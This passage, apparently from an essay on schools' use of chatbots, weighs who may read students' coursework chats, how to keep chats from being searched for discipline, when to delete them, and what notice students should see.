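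Those who favour limits argue that students need somewhere to be wrong in private. A student who fears looking stupid may not write that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4, and then neither the chatbot nor the teacher can help. Others can reply that teachers have always read wrong answers in exercise books, mostly without harming students. That comparison works best when students know beforehand who will read the chat, as they do with an exercise book. Chats also differ from exercise books because the chatbot replies and students may use it late at night.

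Another worry is that a school will collect chats for teaching and later search them for misconduct. The school can promise not to, and can require a written reason and a second person's approval before anyone opens a chat for discipline. These rules only work if people follow them, so a log of who opened which chat would help. Deleting chats early is safer, but a student wrongly accused of copying an essay might need the chat from three weeks ago to show how the work developed.

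Under a reasonable arrangement for most schools, teachers could read their own students' coursework chats, safety alerts would go to a trained person, and staff would open chats for discipline only with a specific reason. Students could learn this from a short notice above the message box: "Your maths teacher can read this chat. If you write that you or someone else is in danger, Ms Okafor will get an alert. We delete chats at the end of term." The notice may make some students more guarded, and the remark about the hospital may no longer appear, because a student who would rather keep that private can leave it out.
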